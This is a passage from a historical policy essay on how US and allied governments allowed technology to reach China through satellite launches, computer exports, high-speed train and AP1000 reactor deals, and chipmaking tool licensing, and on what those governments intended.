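The satellite policy predated the argument used to defend it. In 1986 launch failures grounded the space shuttle and the main American rockets, and Europe's Ariane also failed, leaving a backlog of satellites. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a state company, offered launches on its Long March rockets at low introductory prices. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong consortium partly owned by the Chinese state, and Aussat of Australia accepted. Hughes was building the satellites for both customers. American law classed the satellites as defence articles, so they could not go to China without a licence.

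Ronald Reagan approved the licences in September 1988, against the wishes of American rocket makers. His officials told Congress that satellites would earn more than $2.5 billion in exports over five years. Using a Chinese rocket cut about $80 million from the cost of Aussat's system, and if Hughes could not offer one, Aussat might turn to a European satellite maker that could. The State Department argued that China would enter the launch market anyway and that a licence gave Washington bargaining power. Washington was bargaining partly over weapons. The defence secretary had just been to Beijing to complain about missile sales to the Middle East, and ten years later a State Department official openly called satellite launches a "carrot" for better behaviour.

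The Defense Department also testified that the launches would give "no additional impetus" to China's military capabilities. It pointed out that the United States had already sold China some weapons with more advanced technology than the satellites. Those sales stemmed from the policy of treating China as a counterweight to Moscow.

### Safeguards and waivers

Launching a satellite from China need not teach Chinese engineers much if they cannot look inside it, and an agreement of December 1988 was meant to keep them from doing so. An American aircraft with an American crew had to carry the satellite to China, and Chinese customs officers were not allowed to inspect it. American guards controlled access around the clock. Chinese engineers could receive only the data they needed to attach the satellite to the rocket, and Hughes was not allowed to help them design, repair or improve the rocket.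 One of AsiaSat's owners told Congress that the only Chinese involvement would be to operate the crane.

After the killings of June 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China unless the president found that a launch was in the national interest. Presidents routinely granted waivers under this exception. *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, counts 13 waivers by George H. W. Bush and Clinton, covering 20 satellite projects. The early waivers were mostly for foreign owners who wanted a cheap launch. Later ones increasingly covered satellites for China's own use, which is a larger transfer.

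Clinton also narrowed the controls. In January 1994 he accepted Brown's view, over the State Department's, that the missile sanctions did not cover satellites licensed by Commerce. In 1996 he gave Commerce authority over commercial satellites in general. The shift to Commerce exposed a gap in the safeguards, because the Pentagon had required monitoring only under State Department licences. Three Hughes satellites were launched in 1995 and 1996 without Pentagon monitors. Pentagon officials said they knew of no harmful transfer from those launches, and the Pentagon then required monitoring under Commerce licences too.

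### What the launch-failure reviews passed on

The more serious transfers happened after rockets exploded. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a Hughes satellite, Apstar-2. Hughes and Chinese engineers investigated the failure together for about six months. According to a later Pentagon assessment, Hughes showed the engineers serious flaws in how they modelled the air pressure on the fairing, the nose cone that covers the satellite. It also helped them with coupled loads analysis, which calculates how the vibrations of a rocket and its cargo affect each other. A single Commerce Department licensing officer cleared the resulting report for release to China without consulting the Defense or State Departments.

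In February 1996 another Long March rocket destroyed a satellite built by Loral. Chinese investigators blamed a faulty solder joint in the guidance system, but the insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm it. Loral's Wah Lim chaired a review committee with members from several satellite companies. The committee met in California and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff with no government monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee gave China a report before consulting the State Department, but the company maintained that it had passed on no significant technology.

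A government review in 1998 was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure. This mattered more than what they could learn about the solder joint, because they could apply the same methods to any rocket or missile. The companies passed on this know-how while giving the kind of help that the safeguards were meant to prevent. They wanted to satisfy insurers and launch the next satellite. Lockheed Martin later agreed to a $13 million settlement over its dealings with Chinese launch companies. Loral agreed to one of $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to one of $32 million.

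### The Cox Report and its critics

The *New York Times* reported the Loral and Hughes investigation in April 1998, and in June the House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously, and a declassified version came out in May 1999. The committee found that China had made a "serious, sustained" effort over at least twenty years to acquire advanced American technology, partly by stealing nuclear weapon designs. On satellites, it concluded that Hughes and Loral had broken the law, made Chinese rockets more reliable, and given China information useful for future missiles.

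Loral and Hughes denied breaking the law. The wider dispute was over how much their help had improved China's missiles. Kan reproduces a CIA comparison of satellite launchers and long-range missiles in 11 categories of technology. Six were the same for both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. But John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists noted that the launchers were longer than the missiles, flexed more in flight and had bigger nose cones, so a fix for one might not help the other. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally".

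The Senate Intelligence Committee's middle position fits the evidence best. The committee found no sign of American technology in the missiles China had deployed, and thought that help from other foreign countries had probably mattered more. But it judged that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles. After October 1996, China reported 27 successful launches in a row through the end of 2002. One would expect such a run if the reviews had helped, but Chinese engineers were also fixing their own mistakes, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

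The Cox Report is evidence of corporate carelessness, poor supervision and a Chinese plan to acquire technology, but it does not describe an American plan to improve Chinese rockets. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department, effective March 1999. Clinton signed the law but objected to that provision.

The effects of the tighter rules gave the "run faster" camp some evidence too. An industry association calculated that the American share of orders for large communications satellites, measured against Europe's, fell from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. The association's figures imply that total orders had risen slightly by 2000, and the market slumped only after that, although some observers blamed a weak market for the decline. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) cites the space rules as an important example of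 the unintended costs of export controls.

### A quota on Chinese launches

When Great Wall launched an Australian satellite, it was selling Chinese technology to a foreign customer in competition with American and European companies. Launches are therefore the closest thing in this period to a test of whether Washington wanted a Chinese company to become a global supplier.

The United States allowed China to launch satellites for foreign customers, but on restrictive terms. In January 1989 the two governments signed an agreement that limited China to nine communications satellites before the end of 1994, at prices "on a par" with those of Western companies. China had suggested a ceiling of four a year, and American rocket makers wanted one. The agreement allowed an average of about one and a half.

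A second agreement, in March 1995, allowed 11 more launches to high orbit by the end of 2001, about an eighth of the expected market. The quota could rise to 13 and then 16 if the market grew much faster than expected. The agreement also added a threshold to the price rule: both sides would presume a Chinese bid fair if it was less than 15 per cent below a Western one. If the gap was larger, American officials would allow for differences in the service and could then demand talks. The agreement set no fixed quota for low orbits, where the Chinese share "could be substantial", according to the text reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

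A government that wanted to make China a leading launch provider would hardly have limited its sales and forbidden it to undercut its rivals. The agreements are strong evidence because Washington kept the limits even though they hurt American interests. Hughes complained that they raised launch prices and harmed satellite makers, whose industry was almost ten times the size of the American launch industry.

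The launch quotas were meant to protect American rocket makers while state-run competitors adjusted to market prices. They do not show that Washington wanted to keep China out altogether, since it could have refused the first licences in 1988. The US Trade Representative, Mickey Kantor, called China "a recognised competitor" when he signed the second agreement, the South China Morning Post reported in *Sino-US satellite accord renewed*. *U.S. National Space Policy and Bilateral Launch Service Agreements* (Burnett and Lihani, 1996) notes that Russia and Ukraine had similar quotas. In its space policy, the Clinton administration expected all of the quotas to lapse in 2001.

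The licences restricted China more than the quota did. By September 1994 China was on course to use only four of its nine launches, and van Fenema criticised American officials for ignoring how their own delays and refusals had reduced that number. New missile sanctions blocked satellite exports from September 2001. When Kan updated her report in 2003, China had made no commercial launches since 2000.

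### Raising the limit on computers

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and exporters needed a licence for machines above a set rating. As chips improved, ordinary business machines kept reaching ratings that had recently belonged to supercomputers, so the government raised the limits.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Licence needed for most destinations from 12.5 MTOPS; a "supercomputer" begins at 195 |
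| February 1994 | Supercomputer threshold rises to 1,500 |
| April 1994 | Civilian users in China can buy machines up to 1,000 without an individual licence |
| January 1996 | No licence for most sales to China up to 2,000, or up to 7,000 for civilian users |
| February 1998 | Exporters must give ten days' notice of sales to China above 2,000 |

The 1996 change mattered most. It relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The researchers concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. They argued that trying to enforce a lower limit would burden an important industry and discredit the controls. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, added that a determined user could link weaker machines to do some of the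 work of a stronger one. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the government and had good reason to worry about foreign computing power, had once been active in reviewing computer exports. By 1995 it had withdrawn from the debate, making the "run faster" argument that the industry was healthy and needed exports.

The government's reasoning had gaps. The Stanford researchers also found that many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so the new civilian limit reached the bottom of the range used for military work. They had been asked to assess what countries of concern could do with such machines, but did not. Seymour Goodman, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the government's data were too poor. The Pentagon made no threat assessment either, because nobody had asked for one. The government raised the limits again in July 1999.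 GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), testimony from Congress's auditors, found that the government had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms its case relied on.

American companies shipped China 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without licenses in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and expected to ship 434 in the first nine months of 1998. The exporter had to judge whether a buyer was civilian, which was difficult. In one case, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute in Beijing, and it ended up in Changsha. When American officials asked about it, China's trade ministry said that the institute named as the user did not exist and that the real buyer had military ties. Sun got the computer back in November 1997. China agreed in June 1998 to allow some checks on where computers were, but officials had completed only one by November.

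### Exports first, with the risk accepted

The American government wanted these sales, mainly for commercial reasons. It also hoped to use satellite licences to restrain Chinese missile exports, a different security aim from the 1980s one of making China stronger. Allied governments were no more generous to China. Europe's launch company, Arianespace, wanted China limited to one or two launches a year, while German industry was glad to build satellites with Chinese partners.

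Washington did not set out to teach Chinese companies to master the technology. It forbade help with rockets, and the computers it allowed to be exported were mostly finished machines. In the late 1990s American products dominated the Chinese market for high-performance computers, and China had hardly any competing industry of its own. Officials knew that military users might benefit. Mitchel Wallerstein, a Pentagon official who worked on the 1996 rules, said he had discussed the risk with the military's Joint Staff, which had concerns but considered it reasonable. This amounted to accepting the risk, though after much less study than the Joint Chiefs had made in 1983. The risk was easier to accept for people who expected America to have built something better by the time China had learned from what it bought.

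Washington accepted that a Chinese launch company would sell worldwide, but limited its sales. Nothing in the computer rules suggests that Washington wanted Chinese computer makers to sell worldwide too. It wrote those rules to help American companies sell to China.

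## High-speed trains and nuclear reactors: designs sold for market access

A Chinese customer could use an American computer for years without learning to build one, and the Chinese government wanted its firms to learn. It had considerable bargaining power because state bodies decided who could sell trains and nuclear reactors in China, which was about to become the world's largest market for both. Foreign companies that wanted the orders had to hand over designs and train the Chinese firms that would later compete with them.

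### Market access for technology

Chinese officials describe the process in four steps: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. A Chinese firm first buys foreign equipment and designs. Its engineers study the drawings until they can make the product, and local suppliers make more and more of the parts. Finally the firm changes the design enough to claim the result as its own, and by then it is an experienced rival to the foreign company.

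Sometimes a purchasing rule was enough to make a foreign firm share its know-how. In July 2005 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), required all new wind farms to have at least 70 per cent local content. Gamesa, a Spanish turbine maker, could not meet the target with the suppliers it found, so it sent engineers to teach Chinese workshops to make castings, forgings and electronic controls. By 2009 Gamesa believed it had trained more than 500 workshops, according to *Re-Innovation Nation* (Minnich 2022).

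John Minnich, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, read more than 500 pages of Chinese regulations and recorded every central-government rule that made market access depend on technology transfer, for 420 industries from 1995 to 2015. He counted limits on foreign ownership (such as a requirement to form a joint venture), local-content targets, and government purchasing rules that favoured products with Chinese intellectual property. The number in force rose from 53 in 2002 to 339 in 2012, although China had promised when it joined the WTO not to make market access conditional on technology transfer. Strategic industries, which Minnich identified mainly by their research spending rather than by Chinese government statements, accounted for 85 per cent of the increase.

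Beijing imposed the rules on only some strategic industries, and Minnich's main result explains why. In some industries, Chinese factories mostly processed imported parts and exported the finished goods. Foreign firms there provided jobs and controlled access to customers abroad, so they could refuse Beijing's terms. For strategic industries, the model he estimated predicts more than four rules when the share of an industry's imports used in this processing trade is close to zero, and almost none when it approaches 100 per cent.

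Leaving out imports for processing, China took similar shares of the world's imports of rail equipment and chips from 2001 to 2008, at 3.7 and 3.6 per cent. Yet Beijing averaged nine of these rules a year for rail and had none for chips. Train makers had no Chinese export business to bargain with. They wanted to sell to Chinese railways, which all belonged to one ministry.

Minnich counted formal rules, not actual transfers of technology. His figures leave out local regulations and private pressure, which his interviewees thought was pervasive in the chip industry. One purchasing catalogue, issued in 2009 and cancelled in 2015, accounts for much of the later rise. Missing trade and industry data also cut his main analysis from 8,820 observations to 3,045. The study is good evidence of what Beijing wanted and when it could get it, but it provides very little evidence of what Western governments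 intended.

### What Washington knew

The US government had heard about these demands well before the rail and reactor contracts. In 1997 the Commerce Department's export-control office hired a consulting firm, DFI International, to find out whether American companies had to give up technology to do business in China. Most of the industry representatives interviewed for the firm's report, *US Commercial Technology Transfers to the People's Republic of China* (1999), said that technology transfer was required. Few American companies in China were making a profit, but the representatives were optimistic about their prospects there and did not yet think they were giving up too much technology.

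Many foreign firms stayed because they feared that a competitor would enter the Chinese market first. Chinese officials encouraged this fear by playing bidders off against one another, and the bidders responded by offering more technology. *Divide and Conquer* (Minnich 2026) argues that this tactic works best on the weaker firms in an industry with many unequal competitors, since they have the most to gain from a new market.

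The consultants relied on interviews and press reports, so they could not measure how much technology had moved. But they warned that such deals might create foreign competitors "where they might not otherwise exist". They also pointed out that the export-control system was not designed to assess these deals, and most of this technology needed no licence. From 1999, then, officials had been warned by a study they paid for that American companies might be training their own competitors, and they let the trade continue.

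The US government took a much harder line in March 2018, when the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to retaliate against unfair trade practices. The Trade Representative's office concluded that the Chinese government used joint-venture requirements, ownership limits and its power to approve investments to pressure American companies into transferring technology. The office also objected to Chinese licensing rules that put foreign companies at a disadvantage, state-backed purchases of American technology firms, and the theft of trade secrets through hacking. Donald Trump used the findings to justify tariffs on Chinese goods.

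In a white paper that September, China replied that foreign companies had signed their technology contracts voluntarily and made a lot of money from them, so calling the transfers forced was a distortion. This argument has some merit for companies that could have walked away. It is less convincing where the Chinese state was the only customer, and it is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of rules that Minnich found. In 2019 Beijing repealed several of the licensing provisions that Washington had complained about and passed an investment law that bars officials from forcing technology transfers. By then it already relied less on such rules. Minnich's doctoral thesis, also called *Re-Innovation Nation*, dates their decline from 2015.

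### The bullet trains

Liu Zhijun became China's railways minister in March 2003. Chinese engineers had been developing their own fast trains, but Liu wanted a national network quickly, so he decided to buy foreign designs under a policy that ChinaFile translates as "market access for technology transfer".

Before a foreign company could bid, China's railway ministry required it to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer, covering later improvements as well as existing technology, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier of Canada and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki Heavy Industries all bid. Siemens won nothing in 2004 because the ministry thought its price was too high, but it won an order the following year with a lower offer.

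Kawasaki's deal covered 60 trains, based on a Japanese Shinkansen model, and about 600 million yuan of technology for the Sifang factory in Qingdao. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes the usual terms of such a contract. The foreign company worked with Chinese engineers to adapt its train to Chinese conditions, handed over the blueprints and manufacturing instructions, and trained the staff. It withheld the design principles and the data behind them, so Chinese engineers had to work backwards from the product to develop a new version.

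They had help with this from universities and state laboratories, which the government brought in to study the imported technology. Lin and her colleagues tried to measure the effect on patenting by comparing the years before and after 2004, the types of technology that China had and had not imported, and the cities whose factories had and had not received it. Combining the three comparisons separates the effect from, for example, the general boom in Chinese patenting. After 2004, patent applications for the imported types of technology rose by 42 per cent in the cities that received it. When the train makers and their certified suppliers were excluded, the rise was still about 20 per cent, so some of the knowledge had spread to other firms.

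The increase was larger for minor patents, which cover practical changes to a product's shape or structure, than for full inventions, as one would expect of engineers adapting somebody else's train. The imported designs ran at up to 250 kilometres an hour, but in 2008 two ministries began a joint programme to reach 350. The next year the railways ministry ordered 140 trains for that speed, worth $6.6 billion, from the Sifang factory, which Railway News' *China Buys Kawasaki Heavy Ind. Bullet Trains* (2009) described as using Kawasaki's technology under licence. The order was more than twice the size of the one Kawasaki itself had received.

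### The quarrel over exports

The rail contracts are not public, and most of what is known about their export terms comes from the dispute that began when China started looking for customers abroad. Kawasaki maintained that it had licensed its technology for use only in China. China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims* reported that in the summer of 2011 Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, threatened legal action if China's foreign patent applications broke the agreements' intellectual property clauses.

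The Chinese railways ministry had filed 21 international patent applications, covering train assembly, train bodies and bogies (the frames that carry the wheels). According to Eco-Business' *China rejects Japan's rail patents claims*, an official told China Daily that Chinese engineers had developed all the technology independently. The Japan Times (2011) reported that a ministry spokesman called Chinese technology far superior to the Shinkansen's.

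Both sides could have been partly right. A firm that receives a design cannot patent it, but can patent an improvement its own engineers make. Owning that patent does not give the firm the right to use the original design. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore hold valid Chinese patents on much of a train and still need Kawasaki's permission to export it, depending on what the contract said and how much of the original design remained.

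Chinese law would have made a licensor's ban on exports awkward to enforce. DFI International noted that regulations from 1988 barred foreign licensors from "unreasonably" restricting a recipient's export markets, and the rules that replaced them in 2002 had a similar clause. No court ever settled the matter. Fortune (2013) reported that Kawasaki had dropped its plan to sue and said it deeply regretted the partnership.

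Beijing had meanwhile begun a national campaign to export railways, starting in 2011 according to the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. Japan responded with its own campaign and won India's first high-speed line, from Mumbai to Ahmedabad, by offering finance. China won Indonesia's first line, which opened in 2023 with trains from the Sifang factory.

French, German and Japanese leaders had all lobbied Beijing to buy their countries' trains, and the sales included technology transfer. Their views on the transfer itself are less clear. DFI International found in the late 1990s that the European Union had "fully and officially embraced" technology transfer to China, while Japan had been more cautious about sharing its best technology. But the Japanese government spent public money trying to beat Chinese firms in India and Indonesia, which is strong evidence that it did not want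 them to sell trains around the world.

### Westinghouse and the AP1000

The US government's role in the sale of the AP1000 reactor is much better documented. Westinghouse, an American company that Toshiba of Japan bought shortly before the sale, wanted to build four of the reactors in China. US officials began to support its bid in 2004, and three cabinet secretaries were still working on it in 2006. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export licence covered about $2.5 billion of equipment and services.

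On 16 December 2006 the two governments signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*, in which the United States supported the export of AP1000 technology for the four reactors and for other plants in China. A press statement issued the same day, the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-Chinese Agreement Provides Path to Further Expansion of Nuclear Energy in China* (2006), expressed the government's support for China's use of nuclear power "and the related technology transfer". The transfer was a condition of the sale, and a US cabinet secretary went to Beijing to sign for it twelve years before the Section 301 tariffs.

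His department's reasons were mostly commercial. It expected up to 5,500 jobs in 12 states and hoped a successful AP1000 would help revive reactor building in the United States. It also mentioned a shared interest in energy security. Nothing in the statement resembles the Reagan administration's argument that a stronger China was good for American security.

Westinghouse signed the final contracts in July 2007. By late 2010 it had delivered more than 75,000 documents, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese 3rd Generation Nuclear Technology Development*. The main recipient was the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation (SNPTC), which Beijing had created in May 2007 to learn the AP1000 and develop a Chinese successor. Chinese officials and state media reported that Chinese factories could make 55 per cent of the reactor's equipment by 2010 and about 80 per cent by the end of 2013.

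The most valuable part of the deal for China was its rights to future reactors. The AP1000 produces about 1,100 megawatts. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that China would own any design it derived from the AP1000 with an output above 1,350 megawatts, and could export it under the US-China nuclear agreement. SNPTC then developed the CAP1400, which produces 1,400 megawatts or more. SNPTC's owner announced in 2020 that the design was complete.

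Westinghouse described the terms differently. "They can't take our design and promote it; there are restrictions," Dan Lipman, a senior vice president, said in World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse words on tech transfer* (2007). His remark fits Xinhua's report if the restrictions covered the AP1000 itself and the Chinese rights covered only larger designs. China's rights to those larger designs may also have been limited. Tim Collier, who ran Westinghouse's business in China, told NS Energy that the company still had a stake in any CAP1400 built abroad and that US-China agreements on exporting American technology would also matter. The contracts are not public, so exactly how much control Westinghouse kept is unclear.

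The 2006 memorandum refers only to plants in China and does not mention Chinese exports. The export licence was stricter and limited the equipment to four reactors at two named sites. It became less plausible each year that exports went unmentioned because Washington had not thought about a Chinese competitor. In February 2008 Xinhua, which American officials could read, wrote that the new technology would let China's nuclear industry "go out and capture the world nuclear market".

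In October 2013 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said in Beijing that the United States would encourage Westinghouse and SNPTC to bid jointly for reactor projects. Collier said the next year that Westinghouse would help its partners "expand on the global stage", as China Daily (2014) reported. So for a time Washington was willing to help a Chinese firm enter foreign markets, provided that an American supplier took part. It was no longer willing by October 2018, when the Energy Department announced that it would normally refuse new nuclear technology transfers to China. The department singled out the Hualong One (another Chinese reactor) and American parts specific to the CAP1400, because both reactors competed with American products.

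### What the seller gains and its country loses

Westinghouse's executives knew the risk. Jack Allen, its president for Asia, told the Financial Times in 2010 that the company expected to stay in the Chinese programme after the first four reactors but had "no guarantees". He also thought that drawings and manuals would not make anyone proficient within a year or two, which was true but did not rule out proficiency later. *Next Round of AP1000s in China Will Actually Be CAP1000s*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, describes how China planned to build the following reactors without Westinghouse, under a new name.

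Selling the designs could still make sense. Suppose four train makers are bidding and any one of them can supply an acceptable train. If all four refuse to share their designs, the buyer has to accept a finished product or wait. But if one agrees, the buyer gets the technology anyway, and the firms that refused face a Chinese competitor without ever having had the Chinese order. Each firm is therefore better off agreeing, though all four might have done better by refusing together. Governments had no arrangement like CoCom to stop this kind of competition over civilian trains.

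The company also considers only its own gains and losses. It receives the contract price and perhaps a licence fee, and the managers who sign the deal may have retired by the time the competitor arrives. Its home country gets jobs and tax revenue from the order but can lose later orders, the suppliers who depended on them, and some of the research that profits from those orders would have paid for.

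It is unclear which country should count as the reactor's home. Toshiba and other foreign investors owned about 80 per cent of Westinghouse, so most of any profit would leave the United States. But American taxpayers had paid for the AP1000's predecessor and were covering half of the AP1000's $436 million design cost. The US government was helping to sell knowledge that taxpayers had partly financed, in return for work in American factories and engineering offices.

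China's train makers have since merged into one state company, CRRC, which has about 95 per cent of the Chinese high-speed market, according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021). ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for a tougher policy towards Chinese industry, argues that foreign companies have less to spend on research because they have lost sales to CRRC. That is likely, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. In an LSE blog post, the economists who studied the rail patents left open whether Chinese competition discourages innovation elsewhere. Li Daokui, a Chinese economist, has argued instead that imitators enlarge the market for everyone, a view Kawasaki did not share.

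### Britain and the Hualong One

Britain, an American ally, helped a Chinese supplier towards world markets for a few years. In October 2015, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the Chinese state company CGN agreed to pay for a third of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station that the French company EDF planned to build in Somerset. As part of the same package, CGN would lead a project at Bradwell in Essex using the Hualong One reactor.

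The Hualong One was based partly on CGN's ACPR1000, which was developed from a French reactor that China imported in the 1980s. CGN had replaced all the parts of the ACPR1000 to which the French company Areva held the rights, so that it could sell the reactor abroad. Pakistan was the first foreign country to buy the Hualong One, with the help of a large Chinese loan. A reactor in Britain would have been a far better advertisement, because other countries respect British nuclear regulators and know that they are independent.

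In January 2017 the British government asked those regulators to assess the design, and they approved it in February 2022. They were judging safety and environmental effects, so their approval doesn't show that Britain wanted CGN to succeed. The earlier decision by David Cameron's government to offer Bradwell to CGN is better evidence. His ministers wanted Chinese money for Hinkley and a closer trading relationship with Beijing. They understood that CGN wanted a reference project in a Western country, and they were prepared to give it one.

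The United States, by contrast, put CGN on the Entity List in August 2019, halfway through the British assessment, and accused it of seeking American nuclear technology for military use. The British government later changed its mind. In November 2022 it bought CGN out of Sizewell C, another planned power station, and the Bradwell project stalled.

### Who wanted what

Governments wanted these technology transfers only as a way to win sales. Washington said so in writing for the AP1000 reactor, and the Japanese and European governments promoted their trains knowing that Beijing was asking for the technology. In each case they sought orders and jobs, and only China had a strategic plan.

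The US government accepted that Chinese firms would master the AP1000 reactor, since it supported transferring the technology for further plants that China would build largely by itself. For the trains, the companies' behaviour is clearer than their governments'. The companies tried to limit what China learned by withholding the principles behind their designs.

The governments differed on worldwide sales. Japan competed against Chinese trains. The United States was briefly willing to see Chinese reactors exported in partnership with Westinghouse, but later tried to hold them back. Britain came closest to wanting a Chinese firm to become a global supplier, but it had not supplied the technology, and in return it wanted help paying for a power station.

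## Chip manufacturing: SMIC and the two-generation practice

While Beijing was trading railway orders for train designs, it had no formal rules for a similar exchange in chips. Chinese chipmakers mainly needed machines, and American companies needed a licence to sell them the more advanced ones. So licensing officers in Washington had to decide, one machine at a time, how advanced a Chinese chip plant could become.

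### Why a chip plant depends on imported tools

A chip starts as part of a wafer of pure silicon. One machine lays a thin chemical film on the wafer, another prints a circuit pattern, and a third etches away the unwanted film. The plant repeats this cycle many times, in a process of more than 250 steps that takes about two months. Most toolmakers cover only one or two of the steps, and most are American, Japanese or European.

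The printing step, lithography, determines how fine a plant can make a chip's details. Engineers call the size of those details the feature size and rank plants by it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted a cut of about 28 per cent in feature size as one generation. A plant that moves from 0.35 to 0.25 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) has advanced one generation and can fit nearly twice as many components into the same area.

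Chinese toolmakers could supply very little of this equipment. GAO later reported that chip plants in China spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment and $56 million on Chinese equipment in 2006. No Chinese company made lithography machines for advanced chips, and the United States no longer made the best ones. A Dutch company had bought the last competitive American manufacturer in 2001, leaving Japan and the Netherlands in the lead. Washington could refuse licences for American machines, but it needed help from the Japanese and Dutch governments to keep a Chinese plant from buying lithography machines.

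### An unwritten limit

In March 2001 two American officials told GAO that their departments' practice was to use the licences to keep China's chip industry at least two generations behind the best commercial plants, which then meant about three to four years. One was the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, and the other ran the Pentagon directorate that reviews technology exports.

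This limit did not appear in any regulation. Under the published rules, officials were still supposed to approve applications for China unless the item would make a direct and significant contribution to one of five military activities, such as anti-submarine warfare or air superiority. The Reagan administration had devised that standard in 1983 for China as a partner against Moscow. It closely resembled the list in William Clark's memorandum to the licensing departments.

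When GAO published its report in April 2002, China had already passed the two-generation limit. GAO put the gap at seven to ten years in 1986 and two years or less by 2002. The table gives the feature sizes GAO collected, with a later pair from its 2008 report. The last column converts them into generations, using the 28 per cent definition.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
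|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

China fell further behind until the mid-1990s, then caught up within about seven years. In 1999 it was two generations behind, the gap the officials said they wanted, but it kept gaining.

The auditors attributed the improvement to foreign chipmakers working in China and to the Chinese government's efforts to attract them. Of the eight newest large plants, five were joint ventures and three were wholly foreign-owned. Hua Hong NEC, in Shanghai, was a joint venture between Japan's NEC, China's national government and the city government. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a newer company founded in 2000, had international funding and Taiwanese managers. It is a foundry, meaning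 it makes chips to other companies' designs.

Plants could also make more advanced chips than their equipment was designed for. Manufacturing experts told the auditors that engineers could tune equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron to produce chips at 0.18 to 0.13 micron. A plant licensed to buy a machine two generations behind could therefore end up only one generation behind.

### What a moving limit allows

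A limit set two generations behind the most advanced technology moves forward whenever the industry does. Suppose a generation lasts two years and the world's best plants work at 130 nanometres (0.13 micron) in year 0.

| | Best plants | Two generations behind | Gap if the limit had stayed at 250 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 130 nm | 250 nm | 2 generations |
| Year 4 | 65 nm | 130 nm | 4 generations |
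| Year 8 | 32 nm | 65 nm | 6 generations |

In year 0 an exporter may sell China the tools for 250 nanometres but must withhold those for 180 and 130. By year 4 it may sell the tools for 130, and by year 8 those for 65, which no commercial plant had reached in year 0. China stays four years behind the leading edge, but its plants improve by four generations over the eight years. A limit fixed at 250 nanometres would have left them six generations behind by year 8.

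The moving limit therefore blocks some sales now but will allow them later. This fits the "run faster" argument of the 1990s, and it also makes sense for a military that expects to benefit from having the newest chips first.

A two-generation lag does much less to stop a rival from building a particular weapon, because weapons take so long to develop that most use old chips. The F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, relied on a processor with a feature size of 0.8 micron, at least four generations older than the chips China could already make. The lag could not have denied Chinese weapon designers chips as good as the F-22's. Defence experts told GAO that China's arms industry had other problems, especially in making complex systems work together. A senior Pentagon official was more worried, and expected advanced Chinese chips to go into future phased-array radars.

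### Easy approvals and willing allies

Licensing was generous: from 1997 to 2000 American officials approved about 65 per cent of applications to send chipmaking equipment to China and 78 per cent of those for materials. Measured by value, they refused only about half of one per cent of each. The licences usually came with conditions, such as limits on the feature size of the chips a plant could make or on which customers could buy them. But American officials had not inspected any of the chipmaking equipment in China for five years. The Chinese government controlled the inspection schedule, and most inspections it allowed were of high-performance computers that Washington had since stopped controlling.

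U.S. officials also had little support abroad, because no other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement regarded Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment as a cause for concern. European and Japanese authorities licensed such sales, so a Chinese buyer refused by Washington could order from a European or Japanese company instead. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a research institute in Hebei a machine that can make chips for missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent machine, and the U.S. government sent the German government a formal protest.

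Slow approvals had the same effect. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC of California, cancelled the order because the licence was taking too long, and bought from a Swedish company instead. The Commerce Department later let SMIC buy a more advanced ETEC model.

These cases fit the American toolmakers' claim that China could buy everything it needed from other countries. But the auditors could confirm only two of the six lost sales the industry described to them, so the direct cost to American companies was probably modest. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a congressional commission in January 2002 that the two-generation objective was "not being met, yet the controls remain".

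### Was it a policy?

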